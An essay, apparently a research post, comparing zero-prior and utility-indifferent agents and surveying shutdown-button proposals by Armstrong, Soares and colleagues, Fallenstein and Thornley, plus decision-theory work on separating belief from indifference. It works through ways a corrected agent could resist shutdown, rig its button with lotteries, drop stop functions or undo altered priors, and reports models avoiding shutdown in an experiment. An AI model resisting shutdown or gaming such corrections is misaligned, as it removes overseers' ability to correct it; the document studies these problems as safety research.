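But indifference offers no protection if the designers define W badly. Suppose they forget that a hidden spring might have opened the valve, which has a prior probability of 0.0001. If they gave every other way of opening the valve zero probability, three "open" readings from independent gauges would make the agent 99% sure that the spring had opened it. An indifferent agent would act as if it were 99% sure of the spring, because the worlds with the spring would outweigh those with a closed valve by about 111 to 1. A reader raised the same problem for Oracles, which may care about worlds where a message influences people without meeting the technical definition of having been read.

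There is also evidence that people's beliefs affect one another. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that conversations about a single conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and that the effect persisted two months later. The conversations also reduced belief in unrelated conspiracy theories. The study corrected beliefs instead of planting false ones, so it supports Armstrong's worry only indirectly. The spread may also be reasonable, because someone who believes several conspiracy theories out of distrust for official accounts has a reason to reconsider all of them if one account turns out to be sound.

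### Would the agent undo the change?

In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader suggested giving zero prior probability to the worlds in which a random event sets off explosives that destroy an AI. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect as his own method, but thought it unwise for an AI that was becoming more intelligent. Such an AI could work out that people had altered its prior, and why. It might decide that the change made it less effective, and since it would still prefer not to be blown up, it might restore its original prior.

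An agent that only conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility would not do this. If it learns that its designers set its prior on W to zero, it conditionalizes on that fact, and its credence in W stays at zero. It would also expect to lose by becoming an ordinary agent. In the valve example with the two jobs, it thinks there is a 0.01 chance that the gauge will show "open". An ordinary agent would then shut off the supply, but the zero-prior agent thinks it should repair the gauge, which is worth 5. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so it would refuse the change even if the change had no other drawback.

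The indifferent agent would also refuse to become an ordinary agent. It gives probability 0.009 to a closed valve with an "open" reading, so its expected loss from the change is 0.009 × 5 = 0.045. This is the zero-prior agent's expected loss multiplied by 0.9, the probability that the valve was closed. Changing oneself is one more act in a plan, so the two agents agree about it for the same reason that they agree about repairs.

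Armstrong's argument therefore depends on the agent being able to do more than conditionalize. Suppose the zero-prior agent checks where its priors came from and replaces any that somebody else chose for their own purposes. It could look up how often the valve had been open in the past and reset its prior on W from 0 to 0.1. It would then shut off the supply after an "open" reading, because it had never stopped caring about floods. The indifferent agent's credences already match the records, so the same check would not change them, and the agent would change only if it also questioned its values.

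This is an advantage for indifference, but a limited one, because an agent that can discover why people altered its prior can also discover why they altered its utility, and it may have standards for its values as well as its beliefs. Another participant in the discussion doubted that designers could alter the utility at all, because an AI's utility calculation may be spread over the whole system instead of contained in a separate piece of code. Armstrong replied that a simple subroutine might still make the change.

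His 2010 report calls this subroutine a filter and examines whether it would survive. Armstrong expects a self-improving AI with a filtered utility to replace that utility only with another filtered one, as long as the filter doesn't put the AI at a disadvantage. If an outsider threatened to blow up every AI that had such a filter, the AI would have a reason to remove it. The AI might also keep the filter but defeat its purpose, for instance by placing a higher value on defecting from its human operators in worlds that the filter doesn't cover.

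An agent has no reason to preserve some changes to its utility. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a corrective reward that moves an agent smoothly from one goal to another, which the agent could delete without gaining or losing expected reward. They suggest adjusting the correction slightly to make it more stable. The indifferent agent in the valve example does expect to lose by giving up its indifference, though the expected loss shrinks as the evidence for W grows.

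The following table sets out what each agent does when one of the conditions for their agreement fails.

| Condition that fails | Zero-prior agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't affect W | Sees no difference, and opens the valve for any small reward | Opens the valve if c is above the value of a closed valve, and keeps it shut if c is below |
| Some doubt about W remains | Has no defined posterior, so its behaviour depends on any repair | Ranks all plans equally |
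| Nothing counts in W-worlds | Repairs the gauge at any cost below 5 | Repairs it at a cost below 0.41 if costs always count, and the limit falls as evidence for W grows |
| The agent reasons perfectly | May combine a fixed false belief with credences that contradict it | Makes ordinary mistakes, which evidence can correct |
| The agent doesn't revise its own priors or values | May restore its prior and then act on its concern about floods | Keeps its credences, but may change its values |

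## What if the agent is indifferent only to whether the event happens?

The indifferent agent treats everything in a W-world as equally good, which is more indifference than a designer usually wants. Often the agent only needs to be indifferent to whether an event happens, and can keep its normal concerns about what follows. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good jobs doesn't care how it lands, but she still tries to do well in whichever job she gets. A compensated agent has this attitude because its designers have shifted its utility.

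### How the compensation works

Armstrong set out the construction in 2010. Let X be an event with two outcomes, such as a coin toss, where X = 1 is heads and X = 0 is tails, and let u be the agent's original utility function. Put two worlds in the same group, E, if the toss takes place in both and everything before it is the same. Each group divides into its heads worlds, E1, and its tails worlds, E0. U(E1) is the average of u over the heads worlds, weighted by their probabilities, and U(E0) is the same for the tails worlds. The new utility function, v, equals u in every world where the coin lands tails or nobody tosses it. In a heads world,

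v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The first term keeps the differences between heads worlds, so if one was 3 points better than another under u, it still is under v. The second term subtracts the average value of heads, and the third adds the average value of tails. The proof that v makes the agent indifferent takes three steps:

1. In the tails worlds v is the same as u, so its average is U(E0).
2. In the heads worlds the agent adds the same two numbers everywhere, so the average of v is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0).
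3. If heads has probability p, the average over the whole group is p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0), whatever p is.

Nothing the agent learns before the toss can upset this indifference, because that information is part of the history and so rules out whole groups, never just the heads half of one. If the probability of heads is the same after every history, the agent can also start with a rough correction for several groups together and refine it later. Designers can then check the agent even if they understand its utility only crudely, because the heads and tails worlds should have the same average utility in any collection of groups.

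### A choice before the toss

Suppose the coin is fair and the agent chooses between two acts before the toss. Under u, act A is worth 10 on tails and 0 on heads, while act B is worth 4 on tails and 20 on heads. The act is part of the history, so each act has its own correction. On heads, the compensated agent values A at 0 − 0 + 10 = 10 and B at 20 − 20 + 4 = 4. In the table, the zero-prior agent gives heads a probability of zero, and the indifferent agent gets c whenever the coin lands heads.

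| Agent | Act A | Act B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 | B |
| zero-prior | 10 | 4 | A |
| indifferent | 5 + 0.5 × c | 2 + 0.5 × c | A |
| compensated | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | A |

The ordinary agent would also choose A if the probability of heads were below 3/13, or about 23%, but the compensated agent chooses A even if heads is 99% likely.

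Each act needs its own correction. If the designers added a single number, k, to every heads world, A would be worth 5 + 0.5 × k and B would be worth 12 + 0.5 × k, so the agent would choose B. It would also care how the coin landed after at least one of the acts, since no single k can make heads and tails equal for both.

Compensation also removes the need to find a harmless constant. In the lever example, setting c to 5 worked only while a closed valve was worth exactly 5. If a compensated agent finds a way to make a closed valve worth 7, it automatically values an open valve at 7 on average too, so it still has no reason to touch the lever.

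### A choice after the toss

Suppose the coin has landed and a camera, which is wrong one time in a thousand, shows heads. Each agent has time for only one of two jobs. The first is worth 6 if the coin landed heads, the second is worth 2 if it landed tails, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Let k be the compensated agent's correction for heads. The history up to the toss has already fixed k, so k is the same for both jobs.

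| Agent | Credence in heads | First job | Second job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.999 | 5.994 | 0.002 | first |
| zero-prior | 0 | 0 | 2 | second |
| indifferent | 0.999 | 0.999 × c | 0.999 × c + 0.002 | second |
| compensated | 0.999 | 0.999 × k + 5.994 | 0.999 × k + 0.002 | first |

The zero-prior agent concludes that the camera is wrong, and the indifferent agent acts as if it had concluded the same. The compensated agent accepts that the coin landed heads. It then does the more valuable job, because adding a constant to the utility of all heads worlds doesn't change their ranking.

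This is why Armstrong could tell the LessWrong commenter, who thought indifference was the same as a false belief, that utility indifference does not work that way. He is right about a compensated agent after the event. Before the event, that agent makes the same choices as the zero-prior agent, and an agent with a constant utility does so both before and after.

### Wei Dai's question

Armstrong had already accepted half of the commenter's claim in 2010. The computer scientist Wei Dai, the reader who suggested altering an AI's prior instead of its utility, had found it hard to work out what a compensated agent would do. He then realized that it would essentially act as if X = 0 were certain, and Armstrong agreed. The agent acts this way because, as the proof above shows, it values each history at U(E0), which is what an agent certain of tails would expect from that history.

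Dai therefore asked what the compensation added. Armstrong replied that changing the probability instead would make the AI believe impossible things. He worried that such an AI might restore its prior, and also about what would happen after the event. If designers gave an Oracle the false belief that noise would erase its answer, it would see the answer survive and know that something impossible had just happened, which Armstrong thought was probably unhealthy for an AI. A compensated Oracle had expected its answer to survive, so it can conditionalize.

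Dai also doubted that indifference would achieve much in Armstrong's original example, in which people can blow up an AI that turns against them. The AI would ignore the explosives but still guard against other countermeasures, such as somebody telephoning the power station. Dai expected it to look cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference. He suggested that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time, and said that the method could have better uses. Dai did not dispute this and called the idea potentially useful.

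### A shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, examine a variant of the construction for an AI with a shutdown button. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function, N, and a shutdown utility function, S, which rewards it for shutting down safely.

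If the agent simply changed from N to S when somebody pressed the button, the level of S would matter as much as the size of c did with the lever. If S were too low, the agent would pay to keep people away from the button. If it were too high, the agent might do harm on purpose so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to S. For each first act a, the correction is

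f(a) = [expected N if nobody presses, given a] − [expected S if somebody presses, given a].

The value of f is the same for every second act, so it can't affect which one is best. We can therefore work out the second act first and then calculate f, which avoids circularity even though f depends on the second act and the agent's utility function includes f. Because f doesn't affect the choice of second act, the agent pursues S without distortion once somebody has pressed the button. Before that, its expected utility for an act is the expected N if nobody presses, so it acts like an agent with normal goals that is certain nobody will press it.

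Such an agent has no reason to stay easy to shut down. For example, it might be writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, where leaving out the stop function raises N from 100 to 101 but lowers S from 0 to −1,000,000, because the machines would keep going after somebody pressed the button. With the stop function, the agent values a press at 0 + (100 − 0) = 100. Without it, the agent values a press at −1,000,000 + (101 + 1,000,000) = 101. The agent leaves out the stop function to gain 1 point, because the correction cancels the drop in S.

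### Making bad luck trigger the event

In this model, one correction covers everything that may happen after the first act. The agent can exploit this by making the button press depend on chance. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected N without a press is 10. The correction makes shutting down after tails worth as much to the agent as heads, so it builds the arm.

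The agent would also dismantle any device that pressed the button when a coin landed heads. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to doing damage whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button for it.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it that October, before the authors presented it at a workshop. In a separate analysis the same year, Benja Fallenstein extended the problem to an agent that buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The agent then values the ticket as if it were certain to win.

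Suppose the ticket costs 1 and has one chance in 10 million of paying 1,000,000. An ordinary agent expects to lose 0.9 and declines. The compensated agent with the device values the ticket at 999,999, even though it knows that it will almost certainly lose. If the device fails to press the button after one losing ticket in a thousand, a ticket has about one chance in 10,000 of having won if the button isn't pressed, so the agent still values the scheme at about 99. It would prefer the scheme to doing nothing as long as the device worked more than about nine times in ten.

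Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a familiar objection to evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates as well as what it causes. They suggest that the agent might avoid the trick by asking what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of conditioning on nobody pressing it. They think the machinery problem would be harder to solve, because it comes from the balancing itself.

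### A random event, and the bet that remains

Armstrong pointed out that, unlike this proposal, his own relies on an improbable random event. Fallenstein modelled it roughly as follows. Pressing the button sends a signal down a wire, and a random fault occasionally blocks the signal. The agent changes its goal only if the signal gets through. The correction makes that case worth as much, on average, as the case in which the fault blocks the signal. If nobody presses the button, nothing changes.

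This agent uses the true probability that the button is pressed, but acts as if every press would fail. The lottery trick therefore gives it no advantage. If the ticket loses, the device presses the button, and the agent assigns this a value of −1, the same as a losing ticket with a blocked signal. Its expected utility is about 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so it doesn't buy the ticket. Fallenstein saw no way to revive the trick as long as the fault is independent of everything else and the agent can't influence it, but wasn't sure anyone could prove that no way exists. If the agent could influence the fault, it would press the button itself and arrange for the signal to get through unless the ticket won.

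The agent is still willing to make a ruinous bet. Suppose the signal gets through with probability 0.999. The agent has 100 and finds a businessperson who has 1,000. The agent promises to press its own button and offers to pay 100 if the signal gets through, in return for 1,000 if the fault blocks it.

| | Signal gets through (0.999) | Fault blocks it (0.001) | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
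| businessperson | +100 | −1,000 | 98.9 |
| agent's money, by its own credences | −100 | +1,000 | −98.9 |
| agent's compensated utility | +1,000 | +1,000 | 1,000 |

Both parties agree about the probabilities and want the bet, but the agent almost certainly loses everything. In Fallenstein's version, the chance of a fault is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Another variant, which avoids conditioning on an event with probability zero, leads to the same bet.

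The choice between A and B was a milder case of this. The compensated agent chose A, with an expected 5, over B, with an expected 12, because B was better only if the coin landed heads. A better random event can't fix this, because the agent is indifferent only if it ignores how much its acts gain or lose when the event happens. Soares and colleagues also say that Armstrong's version leaves the agent willing to take bad gambles.

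Armstrong and O'Rourke later applied compensation to a change of goal at a fixed time. When the change comes, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to what it could still have earned under its old goal minus what it expects to earn under the new one. Until then, it pursues the old goal as if no change were coming.

The wristband robot's first goal is to avoid fines and requests for identification, and its second is to sell drinks to people with wristbands. The correction cancels whatever it would gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so at the door it considers only the fines. For a visitor who looks adult, giving a wristband carries an expected fine of 1/300 and refusing one carries 2/300, so the robot gives the wristband. For a visitor who looks like a minor, the figures are reversed, so it refuses. The robot knows that checks are rare, but with bar profits cancelled, even a tiny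 difference in expected fines determines its choice. This agent can't use the lottery trick, because the change is certain to happen. It may still start long projects for its old goal that it will never finish.

### Ignoring how likely an early shutdown is

In 2025, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed another approach, in which agents act as if they could not change the probability of being shut down at any given moment. They don't have to act as if shutdown would never happen.

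Thornley calls a possible life of an agent a trajectory, and measures its length by when the agent is shut down. He would train the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If she had valued the two flavours exactly equally, she would now prefer the mint with chips to the pistachio. Compensation has to repeatedly make the event and its absence exactly equal in value to the agent, but Thornley's agents don't need this equality.

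In one of his examples, an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and people want to shut it down. By giving up one paperclip, the agent can resist and make an early shutdown much less likely.

| Act | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

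An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists the shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, because doing so gives it one more paperclip however long it ends up running. His argument relies on a further principle, that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If you have no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel, for example, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

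Often neither act is better for every length. Thornley shows that, with a few more conditions, the agent then compares the acts by a weighted sum of their expected utilities at each length, using weights that its acts can't change. Suppose it can earn either 1 now, or nothing now and 3 later if it is still running. With equal weights, the first option is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so it chooses the second. Designers could give late shutdowns less weight if they expected to shut the agent down soon.

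Thornley counts it as an advantage that his agent can know how its acts affect the chance of shutdown, so it needs no false belief that might spread to its other beliefs. He also says that Armstrong's agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, but Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version avoids this failure. Fallenstein's formula supports Thornley, because an agent that acts as if every signal will be blocked gains nothing from machinery for obeying one. However, Fallenstein was not sure that the formula captured Armstrong's proposal exactly.

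### Objections to Thornley's agents

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn money for its user by honest work or by theft. Work brings in $1 and leaves a 1% chance of early shutdown, while theft brings in $2 and makes early shutdown 99% likely. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 either way. Work therefore has an expected value of $100 and theft $3. But theft earns a dollar more than work whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that such an agent at least lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to dislike theft. This helps only if people can recover from the harm the agent does before they shut it down.

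His agents can also "manage the news" by acting to make a late shutdown stronger evidence of high earnings. Suppose an agent has already earned 2 and is about to see a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent earns nothing more and is shut down late. If it lands heads, there is an 80% chance of early shutdown, but the agent earns 3 more if it avoids that. It could build a robot that would resist shutdown on its behalf, reducing this chance to 20%. An early shutdown leaves the agent with 2 whether or not it builds the robot. But the robot raises its expected earnings given a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.33, because more of the late shutdowns then follow heads. The agent therefore builds the robot.

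Thornley thinks this will rarely matter, because such arrangements use up resources. If the robot costs 1, the agent's expected earnings fall to 1 for an early shutdown and 2.33 for a late one. With equal weights, these total 3.33, compared with 4.5 for doing nothing, so the agent doesn't build the robot. He adds that the cheapest arrangements will usually be easy for people to spot. His argument depends on what such arrangements cost, and a very capable agent might find a cheap and inconspicuous way to bind itself.

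The same losses matter to Thornley's main argument, which covers only cases in which resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off for some length and no better off for any. An agent may break this condition by accident, for instance by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut it down. The agent may also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips if it resists and survives. In that case, he expects it to put very few resources into resisting, since succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

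Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that technical solutions to this problem, including Thornley's, impose a high "safety tax" by making AI systems perform worse. The theft example suggests how large such a tax could be, since the agent gives up $97 in expected earnings. Thorstad also argues that there is not yet enough evidence that people would find it hard to shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe.

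Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen AI models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. The experiment involved one harmless task and models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence either way about whether a more capable agent would need Thornley's kind of training.

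## Can an observer tell disbelief from indifference?

An engineer finds that an agent has repaired the gauge after an "open" reading and left the water supply on. If the agent has a zero prior on W, she could solve the problem by giving it a better prior. If it is indifferent to what happens in W-worlds, its credences are already correct, and she would have to change its utility. She can't find out which it is by offering it more jobs, because the two agents rank all plans in the same order as long as no plan can affect W. Economists face a general version of this problem, since they usually infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept.

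### Null events

In Savage's theory, which infers an agent's probabilities from its preferences, an event E is null when the agent never cares what it gets if E happens. More exactly, E is null if, for any consequences x and y and any act h, the agent has no preference between getting x if E happens and getting y if E happens, when h determines what it gets otherwise.

After an "open" reading, W is null for both of our agents. Let x be a dry basement and y a flooded one, with ordinary utilities of 100 and 0. The zero-prior agent multiplies both utilities by zero. The indifferent agent multiplies by 0.917, but its utility is c in both cases. Savage gives every null event probability zero, so he would infer that both agents are certain the valve was closed. This is true of the zero-prior agent, but the indifferent agent thinks the valve was probably open.

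Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls an event cognitively null if the agent gives it zero probability, and conatively null if no payoff in that event would matter to the agent ("conative" means concerned with wants). An event can be both. The agent's preferences are the same in either case, so we can't use Savage's axioms to distinguish the two.

In one of Baccelli's examples, you need to predict an election in a remote country and consult a local expert. She believes a certain candidate will win, but she considers him such a disaster that she would not care about any money she won if he did. Suppose she is 90% sure of his victory. If you let her choose between a bet that pays $1,000 if he wins and one that pays $1 if he loses, she will choose the second. You would then conclude that he will lose, which is the opposite of what she thinks.

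### Mr Smith's bets

Baccelli's main case comes from a letter that the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Because he is a surgeon, she wants to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed, and a decision theorist offers him bets with prizes of up to $100 to find out. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x for him. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change the utility of money for him.

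| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Utility of $x if she dies | His credence in success and failure | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| becomes more cautious | √x | 1/2 and 1/2 | different answers for different prizes |
| gives up worldly things | −x | 2/3 and 1/3 | failure is less likely than something impossible |
| no longer cares about anything | c | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |

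The cautious Mr Smith compares a bet on failure with a bet on an event that has probability 1/10 and can happen only if the operation succeeds. For a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the other bet. For a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the bet on failure. The Mr Smith who gives up worldly things would rather bet on something impossible than win money after his wife's death. Each violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

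The Mr Smith who stops caring gives no such warning. A bet that pays $1 if the operation succeeds is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × c to him, and one that pays $100 if it fails is worth only 0.5 × c. He would therefore choose the $1 bet however much the other one paid. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms and are exactly those of a man who is certain that his wife will live. If she relied on his bets, she would believe the operation was perfectly safe when it had an even chance of killing her.

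The last Mr Smith also satisfies the axioms. He values a dollar on success at 0.5 and a dollar on failure at 0.25, so he seems to consider success twice as likely as failure.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Another way to learn an agent's credence is to ask for a forecast and pay more the closer it comes to the truth. An agent that reports a credence r in W receives 100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the valve was open and 100 × (1 − r²) if it was closed. An agent that values only the payment, and values it equally in every world, does best by reporting its true credence. After an "open" reading, the ordinary agent would report 0.917.

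The indifferent agent gains nothing from the payment if the valve was open, so it considers only the second formula, which is highest when r is 0, and reports 0. The zero-prior agent also reports 0, because it believes the probability that the valve was open is 0. A larger payment would not help tell them apart, because the indifferent agent would still value it only if the valve was closed. Baccelli points out that practical methods of this kind depend on results like Savage's, so they have the same weakness.

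The engineer could ask the agent without offering any payment. An honest indifferent agent would say 0.917 and an honest zero-prior agent would say 0. But economists prefer bets to questions because they want to find the beliefs people act on. If an agent honestly answered 0.917 but bet as if the figure were 0, economists would think it was lying.

### Choices determine only a product

The case of Mr Smith follows from a general result. An agent with state-dependent utility values the same prize differently depending on the state of the world. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the utility of the prize the act yields in that state. If we double a state's probability and halve the utilities in that state, the sum stays the same. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, conclude that only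 the products of probability and utility are meaningful.

Suppose two agents bet on whether the valve is open. The first gives "open" and "closed" a credence of 0.5 each and values x dollars at x in both cases. The second gives "open" 0.2 and "closed" 0.8, but values x dollars at 2.5x if the valve is open and 0.625x if it is closed. Both agents value a prize of x dollars on either event at 0.5x, so they accept the same bets.

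An observer cannot tell the agents apart by letting them learn, either. If both see an "open" reading from our usual gauge, the first agent's credence in W rises to 0.990 and the second agent's to 0.962. For both, a dollar on "open" is now worth 100 times as much as a dollar on "closed". Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, note that this holds in general. Different priors lead to different posteriors, but utilities that offset the difference in priors also offset the difference in posteriors.

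Savage avoids the problem by assuming that the utility of a prize does not depend on the state. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *State-Dependent Utilities* that this assumption is not enough unless we also know which prizes have a constant value. They use an example with two currencies. To put numbers on it, suppose that a euro will be worth either $1 or $2 tomorrow, and that an agent is willing to swap a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is low for one that pays $1 if the rate is high, or the reverse. If dollars have a constant value for this agent, it considers the two rates equally likely. But the same agent must value a ticket that pays €1 if the rate is high twice as much as one that pays €1 if the rate is low. If euros have a constant value instead, its credence in the high rate is 2/3, and this description fits its behavior just as well as the first.

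Karni and Schmeidler suggest picking one set of probabilities for economic purposes by rescaling the utilities so that a first small gain is worth the same in every state. With these probabilities, a standard result about when cautious investors buy a risky asset still holds. They stress that the probabilities need not match the investor's beliefs. The method can't be used for the indifferent agent, because a gain is worth nothing to that agent in W-worlds and zero stays zero however it is rescaled.

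According to Baccelli, the observer can safely conclude only that an agent gives W a positive probability if its choices ever depend on what it would get in W-worlds. The engineer could therefore use an agent's choices to prove that it does not have a zero prior, but never to prove that it does.

### Going beyond choices

Savage replied to Aumann that the prizes needed a fuller description, so that Mr Smith wins "$50 and my wife has died" rather than just "$50". Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require preferences about impossible acts, such as one that gives "$50 and the operation succeeded" even when the operation fails. The theory would also rule out ordinary cases of state-dependent utility, such as a person who values money less when ill.

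Baccelli favours a method based on hypothetical preferences, which uses another theorem by Karni and Schmeidler. It has three steps:

1. Mr Smith ranks ordinary bets, which reveals the products of his probabilities and utilities.
2. He ranks imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, whose outcomes include both a prize and the result of the operation. One might give an even chance of "$100 and the operation succeeded" or "$0 and the operation failed". His own beliefs play no part here, so this ranking reveals his utilities alone.
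3. If the two rankings agree about which prizes are better given each result, the observer divides the products by the utilities to find his probabilities.

If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died, a dollar on success is worth twice as much to him as a dollar on failure. The lotteries show that a dollar itself is worth twice as much to him if she lives, so he must consider success and failure equally likely.

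The engineer could ask our agents to suppose the valve was certainly open and compare a dry basement with a flooded one. The zero-prior agent prefers the dry one, while the indifferent agent has no preference. She can infer that the second agent doesn't care about W-worlds, but not how likely it considers them. Calculating its credence would require dividing zero by zero, so the credence could be 0.917 or any other value, including 0.

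This method also relies on what agents say, because some of the comparisons can't be offered as real choices. For example, nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between a world in which his wife has certainly lived and one in which she has certainly died. Schervish and colleagues likewise need an imaginary act, in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. Baccelli argues that if the agent can't influence the event, any complete solution must use more than choices.

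An observer may learn more from an agent that can influence the event, an approach developed by the economist Jacques Drèze. But influence can also make bets harder to interpret. If you offer an archer $100 for missing a target, he may miss on purpose, so you learn little about his aim from his willingness to bet. The lever that could open the valve before noon let us distinguish our two agents, except when c equaled the value of a closed valve. Mr Smith, however, has no way to influence the operation.

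Wakker and Zank mention other remedies, some of which require outcomes that have the same value in every state. The partly indifferent agent's expenses are such an outcome, because it counts them in every world. The engineer can calculate this agent's credence in a closed valve by dividing the most it will pay for the repair, 0.41, by the 5 that the repair is worth if the valve was closed. The result is 0.083, while the same calculation gives 1 for the zero-prior agent. However, she must already know that the agent minds expenses equally whether or not the valve was open, and she can't learn that from its choices alone.

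Wakker and Zank accept that probability and utility can't be separated, and build a theory that uses only their products. The products are enough to predict which bets an agent will take, but Mrs Smith wants her husband's opinion, and she can't learn it from them.

### How unawareness shows in choices

An agent that has never thought of a possibility also ignores it in its plans, but choices can distinguish this agent from one that gives the possibility zero probability. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, proves that an agent is unaware of an event if and only if both the event and its negation are null for it, meaning that its preferences don't depend on what it would get in either case. An agent that gives the event zero probability still cares what it would get if the event did not happen, because it gives the negation probability 1.

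Schipper illustrates this with someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, who compares three contracts. Under the first, the buyer would bear the cost of the lawsuit, and under the second, the seller would. The third is like the second, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit has no preference between the first two contracts, but prefers both to the third, which would certainly cost more. A buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit has no preference among the three.

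The test works only if buyers can consider a contract without becoming aware of something new. If the third contract makes them think about lawsuits, they are no longer unaware of lawsuits. Schipper accepts that an observer can infer much less about unawareness from people's choices if the options can change what those people are aware of.

The test also can't separate disbelief from indifference. Suppose a buyer thinks a lawsuit is likely but expects it to bankrupt them no matter who has to pay for it. If the buyer doesn't care about anything else after bankruptcy, they have no preference between the first two contracts and prefer both to the third, just like a buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit. For the valve, an observer could find the following patterns in an agent that has some preferences.

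| Do payoffs matter if the valve was open? | Do payoffs matter if it was closed? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | positive credence in both, and concern about both |
| no | yes | zero credence in "open", indifference to W-worlds, or both |
| no | no | the agent has never thought about the valve |

### Is probability a measure of caring?

So far we have assumed that an agent has a credence in W, even if nobody can discover it. Some writers doubt that an agent always has such a credence. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four interpretations of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds. They could be its beliefs about which world is real or, if all the worlds are real, about which one it is in. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it.

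Dai leans towards the last interpretation, because a prior always seems arbitrary. It is supposed to represent complete ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. He finds it easier to accept that an agent's values are arbitrary than that its beliefs are.

Under Dai's interpretation, a probability of zero means not caring about a world. This removes the distinction between our two agents only in cases where they already act alike. A world with zero weight adds nothing to an agent's expected utility, while a world in which every outcome is worth c adds c times its weight, so the agents could respond differently to the lever.

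A commenter objected that people could then choose to care only about worlds in which their wishes come true. Dai replied that we don't have such preferences. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, the commenter already cares more about worlds that follow simple laws. The commenter called this a good point but still wondered what they would actually experience. They had tried wishful thinking when younger, and it had failed.

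### Trading probability for utility

A result named after Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker goes further than the rescaling we used for bets. The post *probability is real and value is complex* explains it geometrically. It draws each event, with probability P and expected utility V, as an arrow that goes P to the right and Q = P × V up. The more steeply the arrow slopes upwards, the better the event. If we rotate the whole picture, every P and V changes, but the events stay in the same order of slope, provided that every arrow still points to the right.

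In the post's example, a traveller must choose between a left and a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller initially considers all four combinations equally likely. If we rotate the picture by 30 degrees and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, we get these figures.

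| World and path | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
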